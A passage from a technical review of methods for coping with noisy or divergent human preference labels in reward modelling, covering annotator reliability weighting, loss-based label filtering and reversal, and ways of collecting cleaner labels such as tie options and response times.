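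Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods and tested it with two language models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where it improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to SimPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.1% to 80.1%. On HelpSteer2, it raised Llama-3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, from 6.1% to 26.1%. Llama-3-8B had scored 36.9% before any of this training, so RGPO reduced the damage done by SimPO but did not remove it.

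They also tested the parts separately, using DPO with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without labels the annotators were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for divisive pairs only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimating reliability accounts for most of the improvement, but it also changes how much data the model is trained on. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Some of the gain may come from dropping divisive pairs, which doesn't require ranking annotators. Removing the labels that annotators were unsure of is a weak check on this, because those labels made up only 4% of the total. A better test would treat all annotators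 as equally reliable and drop as many divisive pairs as RGPO does.

The HelpSteer2 results make this explanation more plausible. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record, from first to sixth, as a stand-in for a person. Labels in different positions had different patterns, but each position may contain labels from several people, so RGPO's success on this dataset can't show that it identified the reliable people.

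### Several reward models in place of a ranking

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefMoE* that annotators may judge a robot by different standards, such as smoothness or speed, and that a single reward model has to average them. PrefMoE combines four smaller reward models, called experts, and doesn't estimate any annotator's reliability. For each segment, a router sets how much each expert counts towards the score. A penalty discourages the router from relying on only one expert.

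In simulations of running robots, policies trained on PrefMoE's rewards scored an average of 84.3, against 77.4 for the same design with a single reward model. Both designs learned from comparisons by 100 crowd annotators. With labels from only 10 of those annotators, but the same total number of comparisons, the two designs scored about the same. This suggests the advantage comes from handling varied labels and not just from having a larger network.

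PrefMoE was also more robust to random errors. After the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, it kept 88% of its original score, while the single model kept 74%. On the door-opening task, PrefMoE scored 74.7% and the single model 80.8%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to annotators sharing one standard for that task.

PrefMoE's router does not take the annotator's identity as input. If one annotator prefers the smoother of two runs and another prefers the faster one, both labels train the same mixture on the same pair, and each run still gets a single score. PrefMoE can therefore learn that smoothness matters more for some movements than for others, but not that it matters more to some annotators. It avoids labelling a minority of annotators as unreliable, but it doesn't represent their preferences separately.

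### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

Dawid and Skene's method could identify the annotator who is right 90% of the time because the other two made their mistakes on different pairs. Suppose instead those two paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They then agree with each other on every pair and with the first annotator on 58%. EM will estimate that the two are always right and that the best annotator is right 58% of the time. More pairs would make this wrong estimate look more certain. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the assumption of independent errors "debatable", and for preference labels it is often false.

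The same failure can occur without cheating when only one annotator is an expert. If one pair in five contains a technical mistake that only the expert notices, the expert agrees with the others on 80% of pairs, while the others agree with one another on all of them. The estimated accuracies are then 80% for the expert and 100% for the others, the reverse of the true values.

For matters of taste, the method can ignore annotators who have made no mistakes. Suppose all annotators are careful and consistent, but 30% like short answers and the rest like long ones, and length decides their choice on half the pairs. The minority agrees with the majority only on the other half, so its estimated reliability is 50% and its votes get zero weight. With three annotators per pair, a simple majority vote would let the minority win 21.6% of the disputed pairs. With reliability weights, it could win only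 when all three annotators belonged to it, which happens 2.7% of the time.

This is a serious objection to using these methods on chatbot preferences. RE-PO and RGPO both used MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement to factors such as length, format and vague prompts. Cao and colleagues found a group of annotators with low reliability on MultiPref and described them as noisy. But by their account, these annotators' labels were inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences, which would be equally true of a minority with consistent preferences.

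Huang and colleagues reply that the latent preference in their model is a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer. RGPO's treatment of ties partly supports this, because dropping a divisive pair avoids training the model against one side. One of their examples of a low-weight pair comes from a request for ways to keep food warm, which could have several good answers. But the labels and weights of the remaining pairs still depend on who has agreed with whom.

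The benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem. AlpacaEval 2 uses one language model as the judge, so a policy can score higher by matching that model's preferences more closely, even if it serves a minority of users worse. The judges Jha tested agreed more with MultiPref's crowd workers than with its experts, so a method that wrongly discounted the experts' labels could even score higher.

Developers have also disagreed about whether to select annotators for agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which used agreement to screen annotators for InstructGPT, with Anthropic, which in a 2022 project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and removed only a few whose work was very poor. Trusting some annotators more than others makes sense when they are reporting facts, but being in the minority is no evidence that they are wrong when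 they are saying what they want from a chatbot.

### Too little overlap to tell

Even when annotators' errors are independent, their labels may not determine how reliable each annotator is. Two annotators have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two reliabilities. For example, an agreement rate of 58% fits reliabilities of 90% and 60%, but also 70% for both. Three annotators are enough in principle if each pair has judged enough items in common.

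In MultiPref, each annotator gave about 184 labels on average, but any two annotators had only 2.4 pairs in common on average. Dawid and Skene's method can combine these small overlaps across the whole group, but its reliability estimates remain poor for people with few labels. Huang and colleagues found that their lowest reliability scores, below 0.4, came mainly from annotators who had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would mostly remove people who had only just started labelling.

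Even with a perfect answer key, an estimate of an annotator's reliability is imprecise when it is based on few labels. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 20 labels and 3 with 184. A common remedy is to start every annotator's estimate at a plausible value and let it move only as labels accumulate.

RE-PO and Crowd-BT can work with less overlap between annotators because a model links the pairs, but this can fail when annotators work on separate subjects. If one person supplies nearly all the labels on tax law, the model will be fitted mainly to that person's labels on the subject. Its predictions will then match those labels, and the person will appear reliable whether or not they are.

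More detailed models need more evidence. GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability, so that people would not look careless just because they were given hard pairs. But *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that, for such models, it was unclear whether labels could determine the answer. At the extreme, Luo and colleagues give every comparison its own reliability. A single label can then fit any preference, so their method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable.

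RE-PO and RGPO avoid some of this difficulty by giving each person one overall reliability. They therefore can't represent someone who judges code well and poetry badly, and the experiment by Daniels-Koch and Freedman showed how much such differences can matter.

### What a few known answers add

A gold question is one whose answer the developer already knows. A few can show whether a group of annotators is mostly right or mostly wrong, which agreement between annotators alone cannot. Chen and colleagues simulated annotators who were right only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% of pairs correctly when it initially assumed that every annotator was perfect. Starting instead from each annotator's results on five gold pairs raised this to 89.7%, because the method could then reverse the labels of annotators who were usually wrong.

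Five questions alone are too few to rank annotators, because someone who is right 60% of the time will get at least four right about a third of the time. Their scores work as a starting point, which EM then refines using everyone's other labels.

Gold answers can also make up for having too few annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to only two labellers, both language models. It set the initial confusion matrices from 400 human-labelled examples, because agreement between two labellers couldn't have determined them.

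The gold answers have to be right. Torrance (1994), writing about medical diagnosis, points out that comparing junior doctors with a senior one generally overstates the juniors' errors if the senior is sometimes wrong. If a junior and a senior are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 18% of cases, so the junior's error rate will look almost twice as high as it is. A clean subset used to estimate flip rates, like CleanRM's, has the same weakness.

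Gold questions would help the lone expert if they included technical mistakes that only an expert notices. They can't help the people who like short answers, because a preference about length isn't right or wrong, and a gold question about it would only measure who shares the developer's taste. A developer could instead weight people by their accuracy on gold questions about factual errors, apply those weights only to pairs where a factual error is at issue, and count everyone equally on the rest.

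## Finding suspect labels and dropping or reversing them

A filter uses a model trained on the labels to find the ones that fit the model worst. The developer then drops these labels, reverses them or gives them less weight. Unlike reliability weights, a filter doesn't require a record of who gave each label, which many datasets lack.

### Why odd labels stand out early

A large reward model learns the patterns that most labels share before it memorises exceptions, so a label that contradicts those patterns has a large loss at first and a small one later. A filter can therefore treat labels with a small loss as clean, which researchers call the small-loss principle. It has to do this after the model learns the shared patterns and before it memorises the exceptions.

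Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved when a classifier's loss separates flipped labels from correct ones. With two classes and a flip rate of ε, the best-fitting model gives a correct label a probability of 1 − ε and a flipped one a probability of ε. At ε = 0.2, the losses are 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one. A real model fits less exactly, but flipped labels still have the larger losses as long as its probabilities are off by less than (1 − 2ε)/2. That limit is 0.3 at ε = 0.2 and 0.1 at ε = 0.4.

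The proof assumes that each item has one right answer, that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and that flips are equally likely on easy and hard items. In image experiments where correct labels did not outnumber wrong ones, Gui and colleagues found that some wrong labels had smaller losses than correct ones. They also found that a label's loss varies between passes through the data, so its average over training is a better sign of whether the label is wrong than its loss on a single pass.

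Preference labels often break the other two conditions. If people split 55–45 on a close pair without anyone making a mistake, even the more popular choice has a loss of 0.60, compared with 0.05 for a choice that 95% of people would make. A filter that ranks labels by loss will therefore tend to remove close pairs as well as mistakes. If most annotators are fooled by a confident false answer, the labels with large losses will be the correct ones.

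### RIME step by step

*RIME*, presented at ICML 2024, applies the small-loss principle to robots. A robot's behaviour changes as it learns, so a large loss may only mean that a clip shows new behaviour. The method adds a filter to PEBBLE and adjusts the filter's threshold during training.

1. Before anyone gives a label, the robot explores and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions. RIME trains the reward model to predict this novelty reward, so that the model doesn't start from random values. This is the warm start.
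2. Annotators label some pairs. For each label, RIME calculates the divergence between the recorded choice and the model's prediction. For a definite choice this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that choice.
3. RIME trusts labels with a divergence below −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs. Here ρ is the largest divergence among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
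4. It reverses labels with a divergence above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. The model gives these choices a probability below 0.1%.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, trains the reward model on the rest, and lets the robot practise before the next batch.

The first two terms of the trust threshold come from a proof. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the model gives the right choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its divergence is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. When ρ is 0.5, any label with a divergence below 0.93 must be correct. The term βs raises the threshold to allow for unfamiliar clips, but the proof then no longer guarantees that every label below the threshold is correct.

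### Five labels through the filter

In RIME's experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, the trust threshold settled at 0.972, so the filter kept any choice that the reward model gave more than a 38% chance. Suppose the reward model has so far learned that faster walking is better, and five labels arrive.

| Recorded choice | Model's probability | Divergence | Correct? | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
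| 1. Steady walk over a fall | 95% | 0.05 | Yes | Keeps |
| 2. Brisk walk over a shuffle | 70% | 0.36 | Yes | Keeps |
| 3. Clumsier of two similar walks | 45% | 0.80 | No | Keeps |
| 4. Slow, balanced walk over a fast lurch | 20% | 1.61 | Yes | Drops |
| 5. Fall over a steady walk | 0.05% | 7.60 | No | Reverses |

The share of correct labels rises from three in five to three in four. But the filter has dropped label 4, the only one that could have taught the model that faster isn't always better. Without that label, the model will probably grow more confident that faster is better, and the next label like it will have a larger divergence. If that divergence passes 6.9, the filter will start reversing such labels. The filter keeps label 3, which is wrong, because a mistake on a close pair doesn't produce an unusual divergence.

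### Which parts of RIME matter

The researchers removed parts of the method in turn, with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Version | Walking, reward | Pressing a button, success |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no filter | 431 | 22% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and reversal, no trust threshold | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and trust threshold, no reversal | 693 | 51% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80% |

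The trust threshold clearly helps on both tasks. The warm start matters most for walking, where the robot had only 1,000 labels and early filtering errors were harder to correct. This benefit may not come from better filtering, because the warm start also lets the robot keep more of what it learned while exploring.

The evidence for reversal is weaker. The 29-point gain on the button task is only about 1.6 times its standard error over five runs. A label that RIME has just reversed also has little effect on training, because the model already gives the reversed choice a probability above 99.9%.

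Adjusting the threshold during training matters more than finding the right final value. The walker scored 256 with a fixed threshold of 0.9, close to where RIME's settled, and 468 with the best fixed threshold. A simpler filter that drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of all labels, did nearly as well as RIME on the button task (74%) but worse on hammering (38% against RIME's 59%).

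RIME failed on the walker at a 45% flip rate and on a running robot at 40%, even with ten times as many labels. It did better with human labels that seemed almost as bad. Five students with no background in robotics each compared 100 pairs of clips to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward written by experts, but with RIME the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips, while PEBBLE did much worse. The contradictions were probably not random flips, and some may have been sensible judgments that the written reward didn't capture, as with the robot hand.

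In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) point out that RIME asks for new labels as the robot learns, which makes it hard to use with a fixed dataset. Their method puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, without trying to identify wrong labels. It learns a summary of each set and rewards the robot for behaving like the preferred one. A wrong label puts two clips in the wrong sets, where many others outweigh them. Results stayed steady with up to 20% of labels flipped and fell at 40%.

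### Two reward models that select for each other

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its early mistakes, as with label 4. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, therefore train two reward models together, a method they call Collaborative Reward Modeling. From every batch, each model selects the pairs where it scores the recorded choice furthest above the rejected response, and the other model trains only on those. If the developer estimates that 20% of labels are wrong, each model passes on 80% of the batch. Both models start with easy pairs and move on to harder ones, which keeps either from getting far ahead of the other.

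The researchers trained models on HH with up to 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows how often the models ranked the right answer higher on HH's test set and on RewardBench.

| Labels flipped | HH test, ordinary model | HH test, two models | RewardBench, ordinary model | RewardBench, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
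| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

The method improved the RewardBench score by 11.1 points without added flips and by 9.94 points with 40% flips, the gain highlighted in the paper's abstract. Catching the added flips therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. The method may have removed poor pairs that were already in HH, or the easy-first order may have helped. On HH's own test set, the gain at 40% flips was only 1.1 points.

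A second model seems to help with filtering. In the researchers' tests, the method did worse when each model reviewed its own selections. With 40% of the labels flipped, the two-model method averaged 68.2% across all the test sets, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary reward model and 57.7% for ROPO, which also drops labels that fit its own model poorly. However, the two models can't catch a mistake that most annotators share.

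### Three models and a few demonstrations

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, extended the idea to three reward models for robots. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses for the next model, and the third selects for the first. The robot also gets one to three expert demonstrations, which it imitates both before labelling starts and during training.

On the button task with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Three models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised the success rate to about 90%. The demonstration therefore contributed at least as much as the filter, probably because it shows the robot what to do without relying on labels.

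TREND also provides a rare count of a filter's mistakes, because the researchers knew which labels they had flipped. On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. Out of every 100 labels, 60 were correct to begin with. The filter kept 60 labels, about 48 correct and 12 wrong, and dropped 40, about 12 correct and 28 wrong. About 30% of the labels it dropped were therefore correct. At a 20% flip rate, even a perfect filter that keeps 60% of the data would drop 20 correct labels out of every 100.

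The researchers also replaced the annotator with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 vision-language model. They gave it images of two segments and a description of the task, and asked which segment was better. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. A robot trained directly on such labels opened the drawer about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration. A robot trained with TREND opened it about 90% of the time.

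On the hammer and button tasks, up to 50% of the model's labels were wrong, and TREND struggled too. The researchers blame poor camera angles, the unfamiliar look of simulated scenes, and the model's difficulty in following movement over time. Newer models may label better. But problems like these would affect the same kinds of clips repeatedly, so TREND's results with randomly flipped labels don't show how well it would handle them.

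### Soft labels from preference strength

A developer can also replace each label with a probability. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They define a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's average score across the models minus the rejected answer's. The strength was negative for about 25% of pairs in the HH dataset, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher.

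The method then trains a new reward model, using σ(strength) as the target probability that the chosen answer wins. In one HH example, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice. The strength was −5.86, so the chosen answer's target was 0.3%, which practically reverses the label. For a pair with a strength near zero, the target is about 50%, and the new model learns to score the two answers almost equally.

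To check the strengths, the researchers had GPT-4 judge HH's validation pairs and sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest-strength group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 95.6% in the highest-strength group. This is good evidence that strength predicts what GPT-4 prefers, but it can't separate annotators' mistakes from tastes that GPT-4 doesn't share.

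The soft labels led to better policies, mostly on harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting model's answers with those of ordinary RLHF on 100 harmful requests, and preferred the soft-label model on 69 and ordinary RLHF on 7. On helpful requests, the soft-label model won 24 to 16, with 60 ties. Reversing some of the lowest-strength labels did nearly as well on harmful requests, winning 66 to 10, but made no difference on helpful ones.

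### What filters delete along with errors

Critics object that a label can look odd because it is unusually informative. Suppose only one annotator in four has the expertise to notice a certain technical mistake. A well-fitted reward model will give the expert's choice about a 25% chance, so its prediction will have a divergence of 1.39 from the expert's label. At its final threshold for the walker, RIME would drop all of the expert's corrections.

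The filter would also drop every label from the 30% of people who like short answers, whose choices have a divergence of 1.20. A majority vote would still leave some labels favouring short answers. With only labels favouring long answers left, the model's score gap would keep growing. The divergence of the minority's labels could eventually cross the upper threshold, and the filter would then reverse them to favour long answers.

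Some researchers accept this result or even aim for it. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generators, acknowledges that minority preferences include differences in taste as well as mistakes, but its method still favours whichever label better matches the general public's preferences. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to pairs if a small change in the model could reverse their ranking. One test flips labels according to answer length to imitate a bias towards shorter answers. The method resisted these flips better than its rivals, but it would presumably be just as resistant to labels from people who really do prefer short answers.

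The evidence on hard pairs is mixed. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that removing the pairs with the highest losses on held-out data improved results, although larger models could benefit from harder pairs than smaller ones could. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends almost the opposite, keeping the pairs with small gaps because the model learns most from them. These findings may conflict partly because researchers measure difficulty differently. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) shows that a separate reward model and the language model's own implied rewards often differ on which pairs are good. In one example, the reward model chose a wrong answer, while the implied rewards favoured the right one.

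*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), the broadest test of filtering, compared 13 methods of cleaning on four preference datasets. Five of the methods for finding suspect labels came in two versions, one that removed the labels and one that reversed them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Across the 20 combinations of these five methods and four datasets, removal beat no cleaning 13 times, and reversal did so only 3 times. The best method overall removed a label if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher.

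| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, removed | Majority vote, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting wrong labels was only part of the benefit of removal. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and they note that without verified labels they can't calculate how often a method flags a correct one. Being more cautious didn't reliably help. Removing labels only when all six models disagreed with them lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, and Yeh and Li don't explain why.

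They say that removing 20–30% of the labels works best and that this matches the known noise in datasets such as HH. Their scores don't support this as a general rule, because on UltraFeedback, removing the labels with the smallest reward gaps lowered the score at every share they tried, from 10% to 40%.

Losing data can also cancel out the benefit of cleaner labels. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compared targeted removal with removing the same number of examples at random. On RuCoLA, a text-classification dataset, targeted removal did better than random removal but no better than keeping everything.

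### What each remedy costs when the filter is wrong

Label 4 was the correct choice to which the model gave a 20% chance. Suppose the developer cleans the data and then trains a new reward model, which starts by giving each clip a 50% chance. The table shows how strongly label 4 pushes the new model towards the annotator's choice at the start of training.

| Treatment | Push towards the recorded choice |
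|---|---|
| Keep | 0.50 |
| Give half weight | 0.25 |
| Drop | 0 |
| Replace with a soft label of 20% | −0.30 |
| Reverse | −0.50 |

If the label had been wrong, the numbers would be the same, but a negative push would help. Reversing a label therefore helps the most when the filter is right and does the most harm when it is wrong. Soft labels are also risky, because any target below 50% pushes the model away from the annotator's choice. Giving a label less weight never pushes the model away from that choice, but it leaves wrong labels with some influence.

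The best treatment depends on what share of the suspect labels are wrong. If GPT-4's judgments are correct, reversing the 500 lowest-strength labels in HH would fix 418 and spoil 82, while reversing the 500 with strength nearest zero would fix 228 and spoil 272. If a developer knew these shares, dropping the labels would never give the best average push toward the correct preferences, because reversing them is better when most are wrong and keeping them is better when most are right.

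The best argument for dropping suspect labels instead of reversing them is that developers rarely know what share of them are wrong. The model can't learn the wrong preference from a dropped label, and dropping also removes pairs with bad prompts or answers, which reversing can't fix. But if the dropped labels come mostly from one group of people or one kind of question, the model will learn little about that group or kind of question. When a suspect label might be an expert's correction or reflect a minority's taste, giving it less weight is safer, because the model can still learn from it if more labels like it arrive.

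## Collecting labels that contain less noise

Some labeling mistakes are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards, because correcting them means guessing which labels are wrong. Developers can prevent these mistakes by changing which pairs people see, which answers they can give and how the question is worded.

### Questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, where any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely. A program that tries to rule out half the possibilities with each question might ask whether 4.9 m/s is better than 5.1 m/s, but the owner can't see the difference, so the answer is almost a guess.

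Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, a label's Fisher information about a pair's score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better option. This is highest when the gap is zero and p is one half. But a reward model has to learn a rule that covers many pairs. Suppose a robot's path is scored by an unknown weight times its distance from a vase, and the true weight is 1. If two paths differ by d in distance, their score gap is d, and the label gives p(1 − p)d² of information about the weight.

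| Score gap | Chance of picking the better option | Information about this gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The best question for learning the weight is therefore one that people answer correctly about 92% of the time. Questions with two about equally good options are still valuable when the options are very different, such as a fast path near the vase and a slow one far from it. The answers show how the owner trades speed against safety, although people will often contradict themselves.

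Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the person's reward function. Suppose the person's ideal speed is either 2 or 8 m/s, with equal probability, and the score falls by 1 for each m/s away from it. The program can't predict the answer to "4.9 or 5.1?" or to "3.5 or 6.5?", but the person will pick the better speed 55% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. The first question therefore provides 0.007 bits of information and the second 0.72, about 100 times as much.

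The researchers compared this method with volume removal, a popular method that tries to rule out as many reward functions as possible. They proved that volume removal's formula gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated tasks and 12 about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

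Fewer mistakes can explain only part of that success. In separate tests with simulated users, information gain led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Easy questions also don't prevent accidental wrong answers, which remove a larger share of the information from labels on easy pairs. If 5% of labels are randomly flipped, a label on a pair with no gap keeps 81% of its information about the gap, while a label on a pair with a gap of 3 keeps only 44%.

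In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked pairs of chatbot responses by how much the two models' output probabilities differed. The 20% of pairs with the largest differences produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random sample. They wanted to find the better chatbot with as few labels as possible. A reward model trained only on such pairs would get few close cases, and the studies of difficult pairs disagree about how much that matters.

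### Room for "equal" and "cannot say"

An annotator who sees no difference but has to choose will produce a label that looks like any other. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option to the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = σ(gap − δ), P(B) = σ(−gap − δ), and the rest is "about equal".

With δ = 1 and A ahead by 1, people choose A 50% of the time, B 12% and "about equal" 38%. Without the "about equal" option, they would choose B 27% of the time. The option removes more than half of the labels for B, and each "about equal" label still shows that the gap is probably small.

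In simulations, the button consistently reduced wrong answers. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the result doesn't show how real people would use the button; a tired annotator, for example, might press it to avoid reading.

Developers need to treat "cannot say" separately because it isn't evidence that two options are equally good. The annotator may not have understood them. Developers can leave these pairs out, as Christiano and colleagues did, without losing much data if people rarely give this answer. In one experiment on a simple driving game, described below, people answered "can't tell" for only 2–4% of pairs. But they had just learned the scoring rules, and people judging medical advice might need this answer far more often.

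### Asking how strong the preference is

Developers can also ask annotators whether the better answer is slightly or much better. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes such scaled comparisons for robots, along with rankings of several options. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences seemed to persist more often than slight ones, so asking about strength probably adds some information.

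*ResponseRank* uses the strength of annotators' preferences to train a reward model. People may mean different things by "slightly", so the method compares strengths only within one annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator clearly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D. The ordinary loss is the same whether the model learns reward gaps of 2 and 1 for these pairs or of 1 and 2. The *ResponseRank* loss is 0.72 in the first case and 1.53 in the second, which pushes the model to give the clear preference the larger gap.

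With the strengths recorded in MultiPref, this raised the score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry model, a difference that was not statistically significant over 30 runs. The paper attributes this to noisy self-reports and too few labels from annotators with different strengths to compare. Even random strengths improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, apparently because the new loss reduces overfitting. A developer who sees a small gain from strength labels should therefore check whether shuffled strengths do just as well.

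### What the clock adds

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. Their response times are easy to record and require no extra question. Psychologists describe the process with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time with random fluctuations. The score gap between the options sets how fast the evidence drifts towards one of them, and the person chooses A if it reaches +1 first or B if it reaches −1 first.

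Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With them, it gives a simple formula:

gap = average choice ÷ average decision time,

where choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1. The last column of the table follows from formulas by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*.

| Score gap | Chance of picking A | Average decision time | Information with times, compared with choices alone |
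|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 times |

Response times can help measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If A's utility exceeds B's by 2 or by 4, the person will almost always choose A, so choices barely distinguish the two gaps, but the decision takes about half as long when the gap is 4. When the options are close in utility, response times add little information beyond the choices.

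*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tested the idea on three datasets of people's choices and decision times. The researchers fitted the model to each participant's data and simulated further answers. A program that used the times identified the participant's favourite option more reliably than one that used only choices. Concentrating on close pairs made the choice-only program worse, because those questions took longer to answer and the program didn't know in advance which pairs were close.

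Sawarni and colleagues extended the method to complex reward models and to labels collected without choosing the questions. They first fit a rough reward model to the choices, then use the times to correct it in a way that is insensitive to small errors in predicting those times. For linear rewards, they proved that the variance of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but adding times makes the growth linear. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only an unfamiliar person's choices as examples can't always adapt to that person's reward function, and that adding times removes this obstacle.

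With simulated response times, *ResponseRank* matched an ordinary model while using 61–83% as much data. But real response times did not help on MultiPref, even when the method compared labels from the same annotator on texts of similar length. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so a large part of the recorded time was unrelated to how close the decision was. Long answers take longer to read, which can make an easy decision look difficult.

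Careless annotators could make response times misleading, because a person who clicks at random to finish early will appear to have very strong preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* acknowledges that crowd workers' varying attention makes times less reliable and suggests using eye tracking to filter them. That might work in a laboratory, but it would be expensive for thousands of remote contractors.

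### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers can train people to choose in the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a driving game. The vehicle loses one point per move and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

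Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that collect a coin and score −2 in total, and another shows three moves towards the destination that score −3. The first clip is better under the *partial return* rule, which adds up the points in a clip, but the second is better under the *regret* rule, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best possible play. Most reward models for robots assume partial return.

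The researchers either showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught them to calculate it, or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to choose by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to choose by regret. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, compared with a control group.

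| Method | Partial return, control → influenced | Regret, control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

A developer can't display the number in practice, because calculating it requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training worked well in the original game, but the regret training didn't carry over to the new one. People who received it found it harder to focus, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them. Changing the question takes much less effort, but only the partial-return wording made a clear difference. In a version of the game with random outcomes, another wording pushed people towards a rule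 the researchers hadn't intended.

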